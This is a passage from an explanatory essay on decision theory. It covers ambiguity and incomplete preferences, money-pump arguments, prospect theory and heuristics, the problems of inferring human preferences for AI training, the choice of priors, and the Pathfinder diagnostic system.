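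It may be reasonable to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who can bet on tennis matches. In one match, she knows that the players are evenly matched. In another, she knows that one player is much better but not which. She has no more reason to back one player than the other in either match, so if she had to give each player a single probability of winning, it would be 50% in both matches. Yet it seems reasonable for her to bet on the first match and not on the second.

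Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that an agent in such cases should use a set of priors and choose the act whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. The last column of the table gives these lowest values, if winning $100 has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. The rule favours bet 1 over bet 2 and bet 4 over bet 3. A less pessimistic version takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest values, and it still gives the common choices as long as the lowest value has more than half the weight.

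### Paying to avoid information

An agent who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule may pay to avoid learning something relevant. Suppose she must choose between bets 3 and 4, and someone offers to tell her first whether the ball is yellow.

Without this information, she takes bet 4, for a worst-case expected value of about $67. If she hears that the ball is yellow, both bets win. If she hears that it isn't, she conditions every prior in her set on that fact. The probability of red then ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3, so she switches to bet 3. She can foresee that if she listens, she will win if the ball is red or yellow, which by her present standard has a worst-case expected value of only about $33. If small sums of money are proportional to utility, she would pay up to $33 not to listen.

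Good's theorem doesn't apply to her, because she has no single prior. Her problem is that she expects to make a choice she now disapproves of.

The money pump for independence also works against the Ellsberg preferences. Suppose the agent's ticket gives her bet 3 if a coin lands heads and bet 2 if it lands tails. Her chance of winning is exactly 50%, whatever the mixture of balls, and it stays the same if she swaps to bet 4 on heads and bet 1 on tails. She will pay a cent to avoid swaps that she knows she would make. An agent who chooses afresh at each step therefore needs the sure-thing principle to avoid loss, but one who can keep to a plan does not. For the second agent, the case for the principle must rest on the intuition that unknown odds are not in themselves a reason for caution, which people who make the Ellsberg choices deny.

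### Incomparable options

The completeness axiom requires an agent to be able to compare any two options. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman, 2023) quotes Robert Aumann's 1962 remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. The main argument against it is the small-improvement argument. *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (Bales, Cohen and Handfield) illustrates it with someone who can't decide between a picnic and bowling, and then learns that the tram fare to the picnic has gone up by ten cents. If she had been indifferent between the two, she would now prefer bowling, but she may still be unable to decide.

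She prefers the picnic at the old fare (A+) to the picnic at the new fare (A). If she were indifferent between A and bowling (B), even a small improvement to A would be enough to make her prefer it to B, so she would have to prefer A+ to B. But she has no preference between A+ and B, so she was not indifferent between A and B, and her preferences have a gap. Bales and colleagues think the same can happen in a terrible choice, such as which of two parents to save, where an offer of free grief counselling for one of the deaths would not decide the choice.

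Some philosophers reply that she always either prefers one option or is indifferent between them, and that in this case she doesn't know which. She could then put probabilities on her own possible preferences and maximise expected utility. This reply keeps completeness, but its defenders have to explain why someone who knows everything about the picnic and the bowling could still be mistaken about which she prefers.

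Bales and colleagues also argue that a finite mind can't hold preferences over infinitely many outcomes. Gustafsson answers that the mind doesn't have to store them all, just as a calculator doesn't have to store every sum. The mind only needs a way to rank any two options it compares. This answers the point about storage, but the person choosing between the picnic and bowling has already compared them and found no ranking.

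### The money pump for completeness

Suppose she starts with A+. A trader offers her B for it, and she has no preference between the two, so she may accept. He then offers her A for B, and again she may accept. If she makes both trades, she ends up with A, although she could have kept A+.

She doesn't have to make both trades. She could keep A+ at the start because trading might leave her with something worse and can't lead to anything she prefers. Gustafsson designed another money pump that exploits this kind of caution. Suppose she has A and has no preference between A and B, and a cost of one or two cents wouldn't change that. The trader makes her these offers in order, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

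| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay one cent to keep A | A, minus one cent | A minus two cents, or B | Accept |
| 2. Pay two cents to keep A | A, minus two cents | B, since she would accept the next offer | Either |
| 3. Swap A for B | B | A, or B minus one cent | Accept |
| 4. Swap A for B minus one cent | B, minus one cent | A | Either |

Reasoning backward, she accepts offer 3 because refusing might leave her with B minus a cent and can't lead to anything she prefers to B. For the same reason, she accepts offer 1 to avoid ending up with A minus two cents, and so pays a cent for something she could have kept.

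She can avoid both pumps by always refusing any option that is worse than one she has already passed up. In the first pump, after trading A+ for B, she refuses A. In the second pump, she can refuse the first offer, but she must then refuse the second, which is worse. If she goes on to refuse B, she must also refuse B minus a cent.

Following this policy is less demanding than keeping to a plan in the Allais case, where she has to turn down a swap she prefers. Here she has no preference for A over B, so refusing A doesn't go against any preference. The same is true in general if she knows what offers are coming, reasons backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences. She will then give up an option only if she can still reach, and choose, something that isn't worse. Gustafsson would object that A+ is no longer available when she chooses between B and A, so it should not affect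 her choice. But that principle is harder to accept when ignoring the past causes the loss.

An agent with enough foresight and memory can therefore avoid these losses without complete preferences. That leaves at most an intuition that rationality requires completeness, and many people have the opposite intuition.

### Whether gaps tend to close

John Wentworth's *Why Not Subagents?* argues that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. Wentworth had previously thought such preferences harmless. In his main example, he and his colleague David share a pizza, and each can veto a change of topping. Their utilities are as follows.

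| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wentworth | 2 | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, Wentworth and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. Wentworth vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom even when those two trades would get them pepperoni.

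Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom and the option to swap it for anchovy, or with anchovy and the option to swap it for pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, David's expected utility is 2 and Wentworth's is 1.5. If both give them up in advance, they are equally likely to end with anchovy or pepperoni, and their expected utilities rise to 2.5 and 2. They then act as if they ranked pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which is a complete ranking of the three.

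If one kind of offer comes more often than the other, they can choose at random which vetoes to give up. Wentworth sets the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni. He argues that the same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of those two.

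The argument assumes that the agent considers later trades when it makes the agreement but ignores them when it decides on each trade. An agent that always looked ahead would accept anchovy for mushroom whenever it knew it could then get pepperoni, so it would have no need to complete its preferences. Real agents seldom know which offers will come. They can still assign probabilities to the offers and treat each trade as a lottery, but they may be unable to compare that lottery with what they have. Wentworth adds that the two parties may not find terms that suit both if they disagree about which offers are likely.

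An agent that looks ahead can avoid loss without completing its preferences, but it may also have no reason to keep the gaps in them. If it came to prefer B to A, it would choose B, and it has no objection to that choice now.

### Sets of utility functions and Levi's theory

Incomplete preferences can still have much of the structure of expected utility. Suppose one utility function gives A+, A and B the values 5.1, 5 and 3, and another gives them 3.1, 3 and 5. An agent who prefers one option to another only when both functions rank it higher will prefer A+ to A but won't be able to rank B against either, as in the picnic example.

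In 1962, Aumann showed how to represent incomplete preferences with utility functions. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, allows both probabilities and utilities to be imprecise. He drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and strengthens the axiom that an outcome's value does not vary with the state. A set of pairs, each with one probability function and one utility function, then represents the agent's preferences. The agent ranks one act at least as high as another exactly when every pair gives the first at least as high an expected utility.

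The committee also needs a rule for choosing when its members disagree. Isaac Levi's 1974 theory first allows any option that at least one member gives the highest expected utility. If one member ranks three options X, Y, Z and another ranks them Z, Y, X, the agent may choose X or Z but not Y, even though neither X nor Z is better than Y according to both members. Among the options that pass this test, Levi keeps those that best preserve the agent's freedom to choose later, then picks the one whose worst outcome is best. The first test alone allows either bet in each Ellsberg pair. It also allows trading A+ for B and then B for A, so it does not prevent the loss.

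Giving up completeness also weakens the case for independence. In an example from Lederman, someone wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate for trading one for the other. One trade would give her four apples for two oranges, and another would give her four oranges for two apples. She prefers neither trade to what she has now. A coin toss between them gives her an average gain of one apple and one orange, which she would like. If she values uncertain options by their averages, she should prefer the coin toss to what she has now, even though she would not prefer either result to what she has now.

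Lederman proposes that no one should prefer one lottery to another unless some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies this principle. He proves that, given some other natural conditions, the principle conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a wide enough range of outcomes. He then develops a theory that keeps the principle and gives up independence. The money pump argument for independence can't resolve this conflict, because Gustafsson has to assume completeness to derive the version of independence that the expected utility theorem needs.

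## How people choose and whether their departures are errors

The Allais and Ellsberg choices are also a problem for anyone who uses expected utility to predict behaviour, because a reliable exception refutes a descriptive theory. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) offered 156 money managers two choices between bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. Fifty-three percent of them made a pair of choices that violates independence, so independence does not describe how those managers choose.

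The same result does not refute a normative theory, just as common mistakes in arithmetic do not refute arithmetic. Savage made the usual choices when Allais showed him the problem, and later decided he had made a mistake. But a departure can count against a norm if people still endorse the departure once they understand the argument for the norm. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that many people still violated independence after reading an argument for it.

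### Cumulative prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, the best-known descriptive alternative to expected utility, in 1979. They revised it as cumulative prospect theory in 1992. In this theory, a person first frames the options, which includes settling on a reference point, usually what she has now. She then judges each outcome as a gain or loss from that point rather than by her final wealth.

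A gain or loss of x dollars has the value

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses.

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar matters less the further it is from the reference point. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count for more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion.

The person also replaces probabilities with decision weights. For a gamble with a single prize or a single loss, a probability p has the weight

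w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 11% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 95% | 79% | 85% |

If a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each is w(the chance of winning at least that much) minus w(the chance of winning more). For example, suppose rolling a 2, 4 or 6 on a die wins that many dollars. The $6 prize has a weight of w(1/6), and the $4 prize has a weight of w(1/3) − w(1/6). Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. The value of the gamble is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight.

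For gains, this weighting has the same form as Buchak's rule, but her rule has no reference point. She also defends it as rational, while Tversky and Kahneman call theirs "a descriptive, not a normative, theory".

The numbers in the formulas are median estimates from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The typical student valued four of the gambles as follows.

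| Gamble | Average result | Sure amount judged equal |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | +$5 | +$14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | +$95 | +$78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

The students liked gambles with a small chance of a prize and would pay to remove a small risk of loss, which may help explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. They were cautious about probable gains and took risks to avoid probable losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies.

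### Why people refuse an even bet

Most people would refuse to toss a coin for $100. In the theory, winning $100 has a value of 57.5 and losing it has a value of −129.5. With the weights for a 50% chance, the bet is worth

0.42 × 57.5 − 0.45 × 129.5 ≈ −35,

while refusing is worth 0. Without the factor of 2.25, the bet would be worth about −2, so loss aversion accounts for nearly all of the reluctance.

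Expected utility theory also allows for some caution about money, but it can't easily explain reluctance this strong. Someone with $50,000 whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would accept an even chance of losing $100 if she could win $100.21. The median student wanted $202. Prospect theory's formulas, with the median estimates, give a figure that is too high, about $274. The formulas summarize many choices and do not fit each one exactly.

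### Framing, conjunctions and base rates

Prospect theory also predicts that describing the same outcomes differently can change people's choices by moving the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and only 22% chose the certain option. The options are the same in both problems, but the first problem describes them as gains and the second as losses.

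Other experiments concern belief. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had campaigned for social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

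People also neglect base rates, meaning how common something is before considering the evidence in a particular case. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and staff at Harvard Medical School how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false positive rate. If the test never misses a case, the answer is about 2%, because there are roughly 50 false positives for each true one. Eleven people gave that answer, while 27 said 95%.

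Prospect theory's original findings have held up well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated 17 of the choices from the 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The combined results matched the original for 94% of the choices and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between choices that had supported the theory. But most effects were smaller than in 1979, and the weakest was the switch from caution over gains to risk-taking over losses.

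Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory could account for 91% of the pairs of choices and expected utility theory for about 44%. Prospect theory has an advantage in this comparison because it is more flexible, and any pair that fits expected utility also fits some version of it. The study tested the general patterns, so it doesn't confirm the 1992 estimates.

### The case for calling them errors

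Kahneman and Tversky attributed many of these results to heuristics, or rules of thumb. For example, people may judge how probable something is by how typical it seems, and Linda seems more like a feminist than a bank teller. Such a rule often works, but it fails in predictable ways, much as the cues we use to judge distance also produce optical illusions.

Carelessness does not fully explain these departures. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their monthly income in one session. On average, the students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

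The case for calling a departure an error is strongest for framing effects, since few people would say that lives matter more when the question mentions saving them. Loss aversion is harder to judge, because someone who finds losses very painful has a reason to avoid them. But someone who is offered an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and refuses it 100 times, gives up an expected $5,000. Accepting every time would have given her only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall. If she would change her mind on seeing those figures, it is reasonable to call her refusals a mistake.

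### Rules of thumb that fit their environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a rule of thumb should be judged by how well it works in the environment where people use it, not by whether it obeys the laws of probability. This view is known as ecological rationality. His best-known example, developed with Daniel Goldstein, is take-the-best. Suppose someone wants to know which of two German cities has more people.

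1. If she recognises only one of them, she chooses that one.
2. Otherwise, she considers the most reliable clue, such as whether a city is the national capital. A clue's reliability is how often it points to the larger city when it distinguishes between two.
3. If the clue favours one city, she chooses that city and ignores all other information.
4. If it doesn't, she moves to the next most reliable clue, and guesses if she runs out.

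Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, which weights every clue and adds up the results. They used 20 real data sets, on subjects such as house prices and school dropout rates, and tested each method on cases they had not used to fit it.

| Method | Clues used on average | Correct on cases used for fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
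| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did better on the old cases and worse on the new ones because it overfitted, meaning that it fitted chance patterns in a small sample. Take-the-best has less to estimate, so it is less prone to overfitting. It also suits some environments better than others. If four clues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later clues together can never outweigh the first one that distinguishes the cities, so ignoring them doesn't change the choice. But if all four deserve equal weight, take-the-best may choose the city favored by one clue when the other three favor the other city.

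Victor DeMiguel and colleagues found the same thing in investing. None of the 14 portfolio models they tested did consistently better on new data than dividing money equally among the available assets. They calculated that the standard model would need about 3,000 months of data to beat this simple rule with 25 assets.

Despite these results, using all the information well can be better than ignoring some of it. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best is equivalent to a Bayesian model with an extremely strong prior about how the clues should be weighted. Models with priors of moderate strength, which use all the clues but limit the influence of a small sample, usually predicted best. Simple rules therefore protect well against overfitting, but a good prior can protect better. Another argument for rules of thumb is that they save time and computation.

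### Whether the experimenters applied the wrong norm

Some critics accept the laws of probability but deny that the participants broke them. In the Linda problem, participants might take "probable" to mean "plausible", or assume that "bank teller" means one who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested the second possibility by changing the option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% of participants ranked the conjunction as more probable, so this misreading explains some of the errors but not most.

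Asking about numbers of people helps more. In another of their problems, 65% of participants gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this mistake. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that replacing probabilities with counts like those in the clinic example raised the share of correct Bayesian answers from 16% to 46%. Most answers were still wrong with counts, but the experiment shows that some failures come from the format of the question.

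The experimenter may also have assumed the wrong prior. Doctors rarely test people at random. If half of the people they tested had the disease, 95% would be the right answer to the Harvard question. As for the disease that threatens 600 people, David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the two problems different. In his experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the options said "exactly 200" and "exactly 400".

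### Learning what people want from their choices

Developers who want an AI system to infer people's preferences from their behaviour have to take a position in this dispute. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's actions and looks for a utility function that would explain them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people which of two answers from a language model is better, and train the model to give answers that people seem to value. Both methods need a model of how choices depend on utilities.

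The usual one is the softmax model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person chooses option a is

P(a) = e^(β·u(a)) / Σ e^(β·u(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options b, and β measures how reliably she chooses what she values. If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, she picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. At β = 0 she chooses at random.

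This model allows for random slips, which tend to cancel out as the system sees more choices, but not for systematic errors. Suppose someone wants only to maximise her money, but loss aversion makes her refuse a certain bet 95% of the time. The bet offers an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, so it gains $25 on average. For any positive β, the softmax model gives the better of two options a probability above 50%, so it cannot fit her behaviour if the system correctly assumes that she wants only to maximise her money. The system will conclude that she wants something else, and further refusals will make it more confident.

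Another weakness, discussed in *LESS is More* (2020), is that duplicate options distort the model's predictions. If a traveller values a car and a bus equally, the model gives each a probability of one-half. Adding a second, identical bus raises the predicted probability that she goes by bus to two-thirds. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfect softmax chooser would have to know the exact value of every option, and people do not.

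Softmax is still safer than assuming that people choose perfectly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that assuming perfect choice tolerates no error in the model of behaviour, while softmax tolerates many kinds. For example, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a system with the wrong β can still rank courses of action correctly. But none of the standard models tolerates a mistake about how much the person discounts the future or how her actions affect the world.

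Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulations to measure the harm from misjudging people's biases. They gave artificial people known utilities and biases such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, then had a program infer the utilities from their behaviour. Treating a biased person's errors as random could be worse than ignoring her choices and keeping the prior. In many cases, the program did much better if it knew the type of bias, even if it was wrong about the strength.

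A bias can even help a program infer someone's preferences, if the program knows about the bias. In one simulation, a rational driver merged into traffic in the same way whether or not she cared about speed, while a short-sighted driver who cared about speed pulled out to overtake. Only the short-sighted driver's behaviour revealed her preference. Researchers can check such inferences against the true utilities in a simulation, but they don't know the true utilities of real people.

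### Why choices cannot separate values from errors

A system might try to learn people's biases from the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that it can't learn them without further assumptions. The paper divides an agent into a utility function and a planner, which turns the utility function into behaviour. Any utility function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. For example, here are four explanations for why someone always refuses the $150 bet.

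| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Money | With a bias against losses |
| Refusing bets | Perfectly |
| Accepting bets | By always doing the opposite of what she values |
| Nothing | By a fixed habit of refusing |

More observations would not help, because each explanation can be extended to fit everything she does. Asking her about her aims does not solve the problem either, because her answers are also behaviour. When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this favours the wrong explanations here. The last three explanations need little more than a description of what she does, while a realistic account of human biases is long and detailed. Reversing both the utility function and the planner also adds almost no complexity, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

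People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as reasonable, and that a machine would need some of these assumptions too.

Experiments on the person can sometimes help, given enough assumptions about how she learns. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. She sees a 70% success rate and chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if the option really succeeded 70% of the time, so the observer can't tell the two users apart.

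Confirmation bias, in which a user discounts bad results more when she already expects good ones, is easier to detect. If the observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give it up, but a biased user who is confident enough will keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test can be made as reliable as the observer likes, but it requires deliberately giving the user bad results.

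An unbiased person can still look unreliable if she has to choose between options she can't compare. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that human feedback usually requires a choice between two answers. Someone with no preference either way may choose differently on different days, and the system will treat this as a failure of rationality.

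Developers can supply the missing assumptions through a separate judge. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate how likely each human choice was to reflect a bias, and lowered β for the suspect choices so that they counted less in training. They tested this on questions with known answers, using simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with a fixed β gave the unbiased answer about 2% of the time, compared with 68% for one trained with the adjusted β. The benefit depended on how well the judge detected each type of bias, and was at most one percentage point for the four types it detected little better than chance.

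## Where the options, probabilities and values come from

A machine that infers someone's values from her choices needs assumptions about which choices are mistakes, and expected utility theory does not supply them. The theory also leaves the acts, states, probabilities and utilities in its formula unspecified, so people can apply it to any subject. In chess, the states might be the opponent's possible replies, with utilities of 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss. For an investor, they might be next year's share prices, with utility equal to the logarithm of her wealth. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the questions of which values are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

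The drawback of this generality is that a small change in the inputs can reverse the advice. The doctor in the clinic example began with a 1% probability of disease, and after one positive test her better choice was not to treat. Suppose a colleague begins with 2%. The positive test raises his odds from 2:98 to 20:98, a probability of about 17%, which is above the 11% threshold for treatment. He should therefore treat the same patient after the same result, even though both doctors are coherent and update by Bayes' rule.

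| Change to the example | Probability of disease after one positive test | EU of treating | EU of not treating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 89.1 | 90.8 | Do not treat |
| Prior of 2% instead of 1% | 16.9% | 88.3 | 83.1 | Treat |
| Utility of needless treatment 92 instead of 90 | 9.2% | 90.9 | 90.8 | Treat |
| Second test available | 9.2% | 89.1 | 90.8 | Test again (96.6) |

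A doctor who has not thought of repeating the test compares only the two acts she has in mind. She gives up 5.8 points of expected utility, and she cannot tell from her calculation that an option is missing.

Both doctors may have good data. Perhaps 1% of all patients with this complaint have the disease, and 2% of those over 60 do. If the patient is 65, the second figure seems better. But a narrower group, such as diabetics over 60, may contain too few patients to give a reliable figure. Bayes' rule does not determine which group to use.

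### Choosing the options and states

Savage illustrated his theory with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With two states (the egg is good or rotten) and three acts, there are only six outcomes. Savage called a simplified problem of this kind a small world.

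Savage explained the limits of his decision theory with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one with some bridges that you cannot cross until you reach them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world, though many later Bayesians treat it as the rational way to make any choice. Savage thought that nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every possibility in advance.

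*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts two engineering problems. A manufacturer of tin cans can safely claim that no other design uses less tin, but the designer of an aircraft's flight control system can't make a similar claim, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain to list. The designer can still build a model and find the best design within it, but "best" then applies only to the conditions in the model.

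Savage hoped that a well-chosen small world would give the same answer as a fuller analysis, but nothing inside the small world can confirm this. If the cook forgets about saucers, the remaining two acts still make a coherent decision problem, but its solution is different.

Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* divides reasoning under uncertainty into formulating the problem, updating beliefs and choosing an act. Probability and utility theory cover updating and choosing. At the time, there was no formal theory of formulating the problem, and engineers usually asked an expert to list the relevant propositions and how they depend on one another. The axioms of probability and utility do not determine which propositions to include or how much detail to give. One could treat the choice of a model as another decision and weigh the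 benefit of a more detailed model against the effort of building it, but someone would then have to list the candidate models and estimate how useful each would be.

### Choosing the prior

Subjective Bayesians, such as de Finetti and Savage, allow any coherent prior. Their main defence is that shared evidence tends to remove disagreement. If the patient tests positive a second time, the two doctors' probabilities rise to 50% and 67%, and both should treat. A third positive test would raise the probabilities to 91% and 95%. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two agents who see the same evidence will almost certainly come to agree in the long run, as long as neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible. This helps scientists who can keep collecting data, but a patient may need a decision after one test.

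Objective Bayesians think that an agent's information, or lack of it, determines which prior is correct. The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities the agent has no reason to distinguish. The physicist E. T. Jaynes generalised it. Under his rule, the agent uses the prior with the highest entropy among those that fit what it knows. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out the probabilities are. For example, if a doctor knows only that a patient has one of three diseases and that the first has a probability of 40%, the rule gives 30% to each of the others.

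The probabilities these rules give depend on how the agent describes the possibilities. Van Fraassen imagines a factory that makes cubes of varying size. Suppose the sides are at most 2 centimetres long, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre. If we spread our probability evenly over side length, the answer is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the area of a face, which is at most 4 square centimetres, the answer is 1/4, and if we use volume it is 1/8. We are equally ignorant in each case, and the answers differ only because we chose different quantities to measure.

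The statistician Harold Jeffreys found a rule for choosing a prior that gives the same answer whichever quantity one uses to describe the problem. But the prior it gives depends on the experiment. Someone who plans to toss a coin ten times gets a different prior from someone who plans to toss it until it lands heads, although neither plan is evidence about the coin.

A universal prior, like AIXI's, favours hypotheses with short programs, so it depends on the programming language used. The choice of language matters little over many predictions, but it can determine a single decision. Shortening a program by one bit doubles the prior weight of its hypothesis, and doubling the odds of disease is enough to make the doctor treat. The length of the same hypothesis's program can easily differ by far more than one bit between general-purpose languages.

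### Eliciting values

An analyst can estimate utilities by offering lotteries, as with the traveller who was indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. But the conclusion that Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 assumes that she weights outcomes by their probabilities. If she treats probabilities as Tversky and Kahneman's median student did, she gives a 3/4 chance of a gain a weight of only about 0.57. Bangkok's utility for her would then be about 0.57, and the analyst's figure would be too high because it includes some of her dislike of uncertainty.

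A person may also have no settled value to find. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction, including with the system trying to learn those preferences. It adds that preferences exist at several levels and over different periods. For example, someone may want another cigarette now and want to be a non-smoker next year. A questionnaire can record both preferences, but the analyst must decide which should count.

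### Pathfinder

The Pathfinder project shows how much a working system needs besides the theory. It began in 1983 at Stanford University and the University of Southern California to help pathologists diagnose diseases from lymph node tissue, which is difficult. In one large study of lymphomas, experts changed as many as 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses for certain diseases. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes a version that covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features, such as the proportion of a tissue section that follicles occupy.

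Pathfinder used decision theory for three calculations. It used Bayes' rule to find the probability of each disease from the features a pathologist reported. It could also compute the expected utility of each possible diagnosis. To recommend the next observation, it estimated how much each one would improve the expected utility of the diagnosis, subtracted its cost, and chose the one with the highest net value. To keep this last calculation manageable, it assumed that the pathologist would make a diagnosis after one more observation, which can be a mistake when two observations are useful only together.

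The pathologists supplied nearly everything else. They listed the diseases and features, and defined the features. One expert had called Sternberg-Reed cells "rare" if there were one to five in four square centimetres of tissue, and another if there were one to ten. Four experts discussed such differences, and Bharat Nathwani, the project's main expert, decided when they could not agree. The latest version needed over 14,000 probabilities, some as small as one in a million. Measuring them all would have taken too much time and money, so most came from expert judgement.

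The utilities came from Nathwani too. For every pair of diseases, the developers needed to know how bad it would be to have one and be diagnosed with the other. The consequences ranged from a few weeks of unnecessary antibiotics to death. To put them on one scale, the developers asked what he would pay to avoid small risks of dying, and settled on $20 for each one-in-a-million chance. If he would pay $100 to avoid a course of antibiotics, the course was as bad as a five-in-a-million chance of death and had a utility of 0.999995. For serious outcomes, they asked him to imagine a pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly, and asked what risk of death he would accept.

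These answers come from one pathologist, but the patient has to live with the result. Given a 90% chance of mononucleosis, which is benign, and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, one patient might want treatment for Hodgkin's at once and another might prefer to wait. Heckerman and colleagues found that changing the utilities to suit a different patient could significantly change the recommended diagnosis, so they limited Pathfinder to reporting probabilities and suggesting what to look for next. In an informal study, those suggestions were often similar even with very crude utilities that counted only whether the diagnosis confused a benign disease with a malignant one.

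The evaluations support the use of probability. An early version combined evidence using the Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival to probability that lets an expert assign support to sets of hypotheses. Without telling the expert, the developers replaced this with Bayes' rule, assuming that features were independent given the disease. After a few cases, he exclaimed that the diagnoses had improved. In a later formal study, the Bayesian method also agreed with the expert more often than MYCIN's certainty factors did. Heckerman and colleagues then built a version that allowed for the main dependencies between features, and a formal evaluation found it at least as accurate as the expert.

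The comparison measured how closely each method agreed with the expert. It shows that Bayes' rule combined the evidence more as he did than the other methods did, but it is weaker evidence about whether his judgements were correct. The first Bayesian version also gave every disease the same prior, so its results depended on how pathologists classify diseases. The list in the 1992 article has 62 entries, nine of them types of Hodgkin's lymphoma, so equal priors would give Hodgkin's a total probability of 9/62, or about 15%. If the list had treated Hodgkin's as a single disease, its probability would have been 1/54, or about 2%.

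### Whether ends can be irrational

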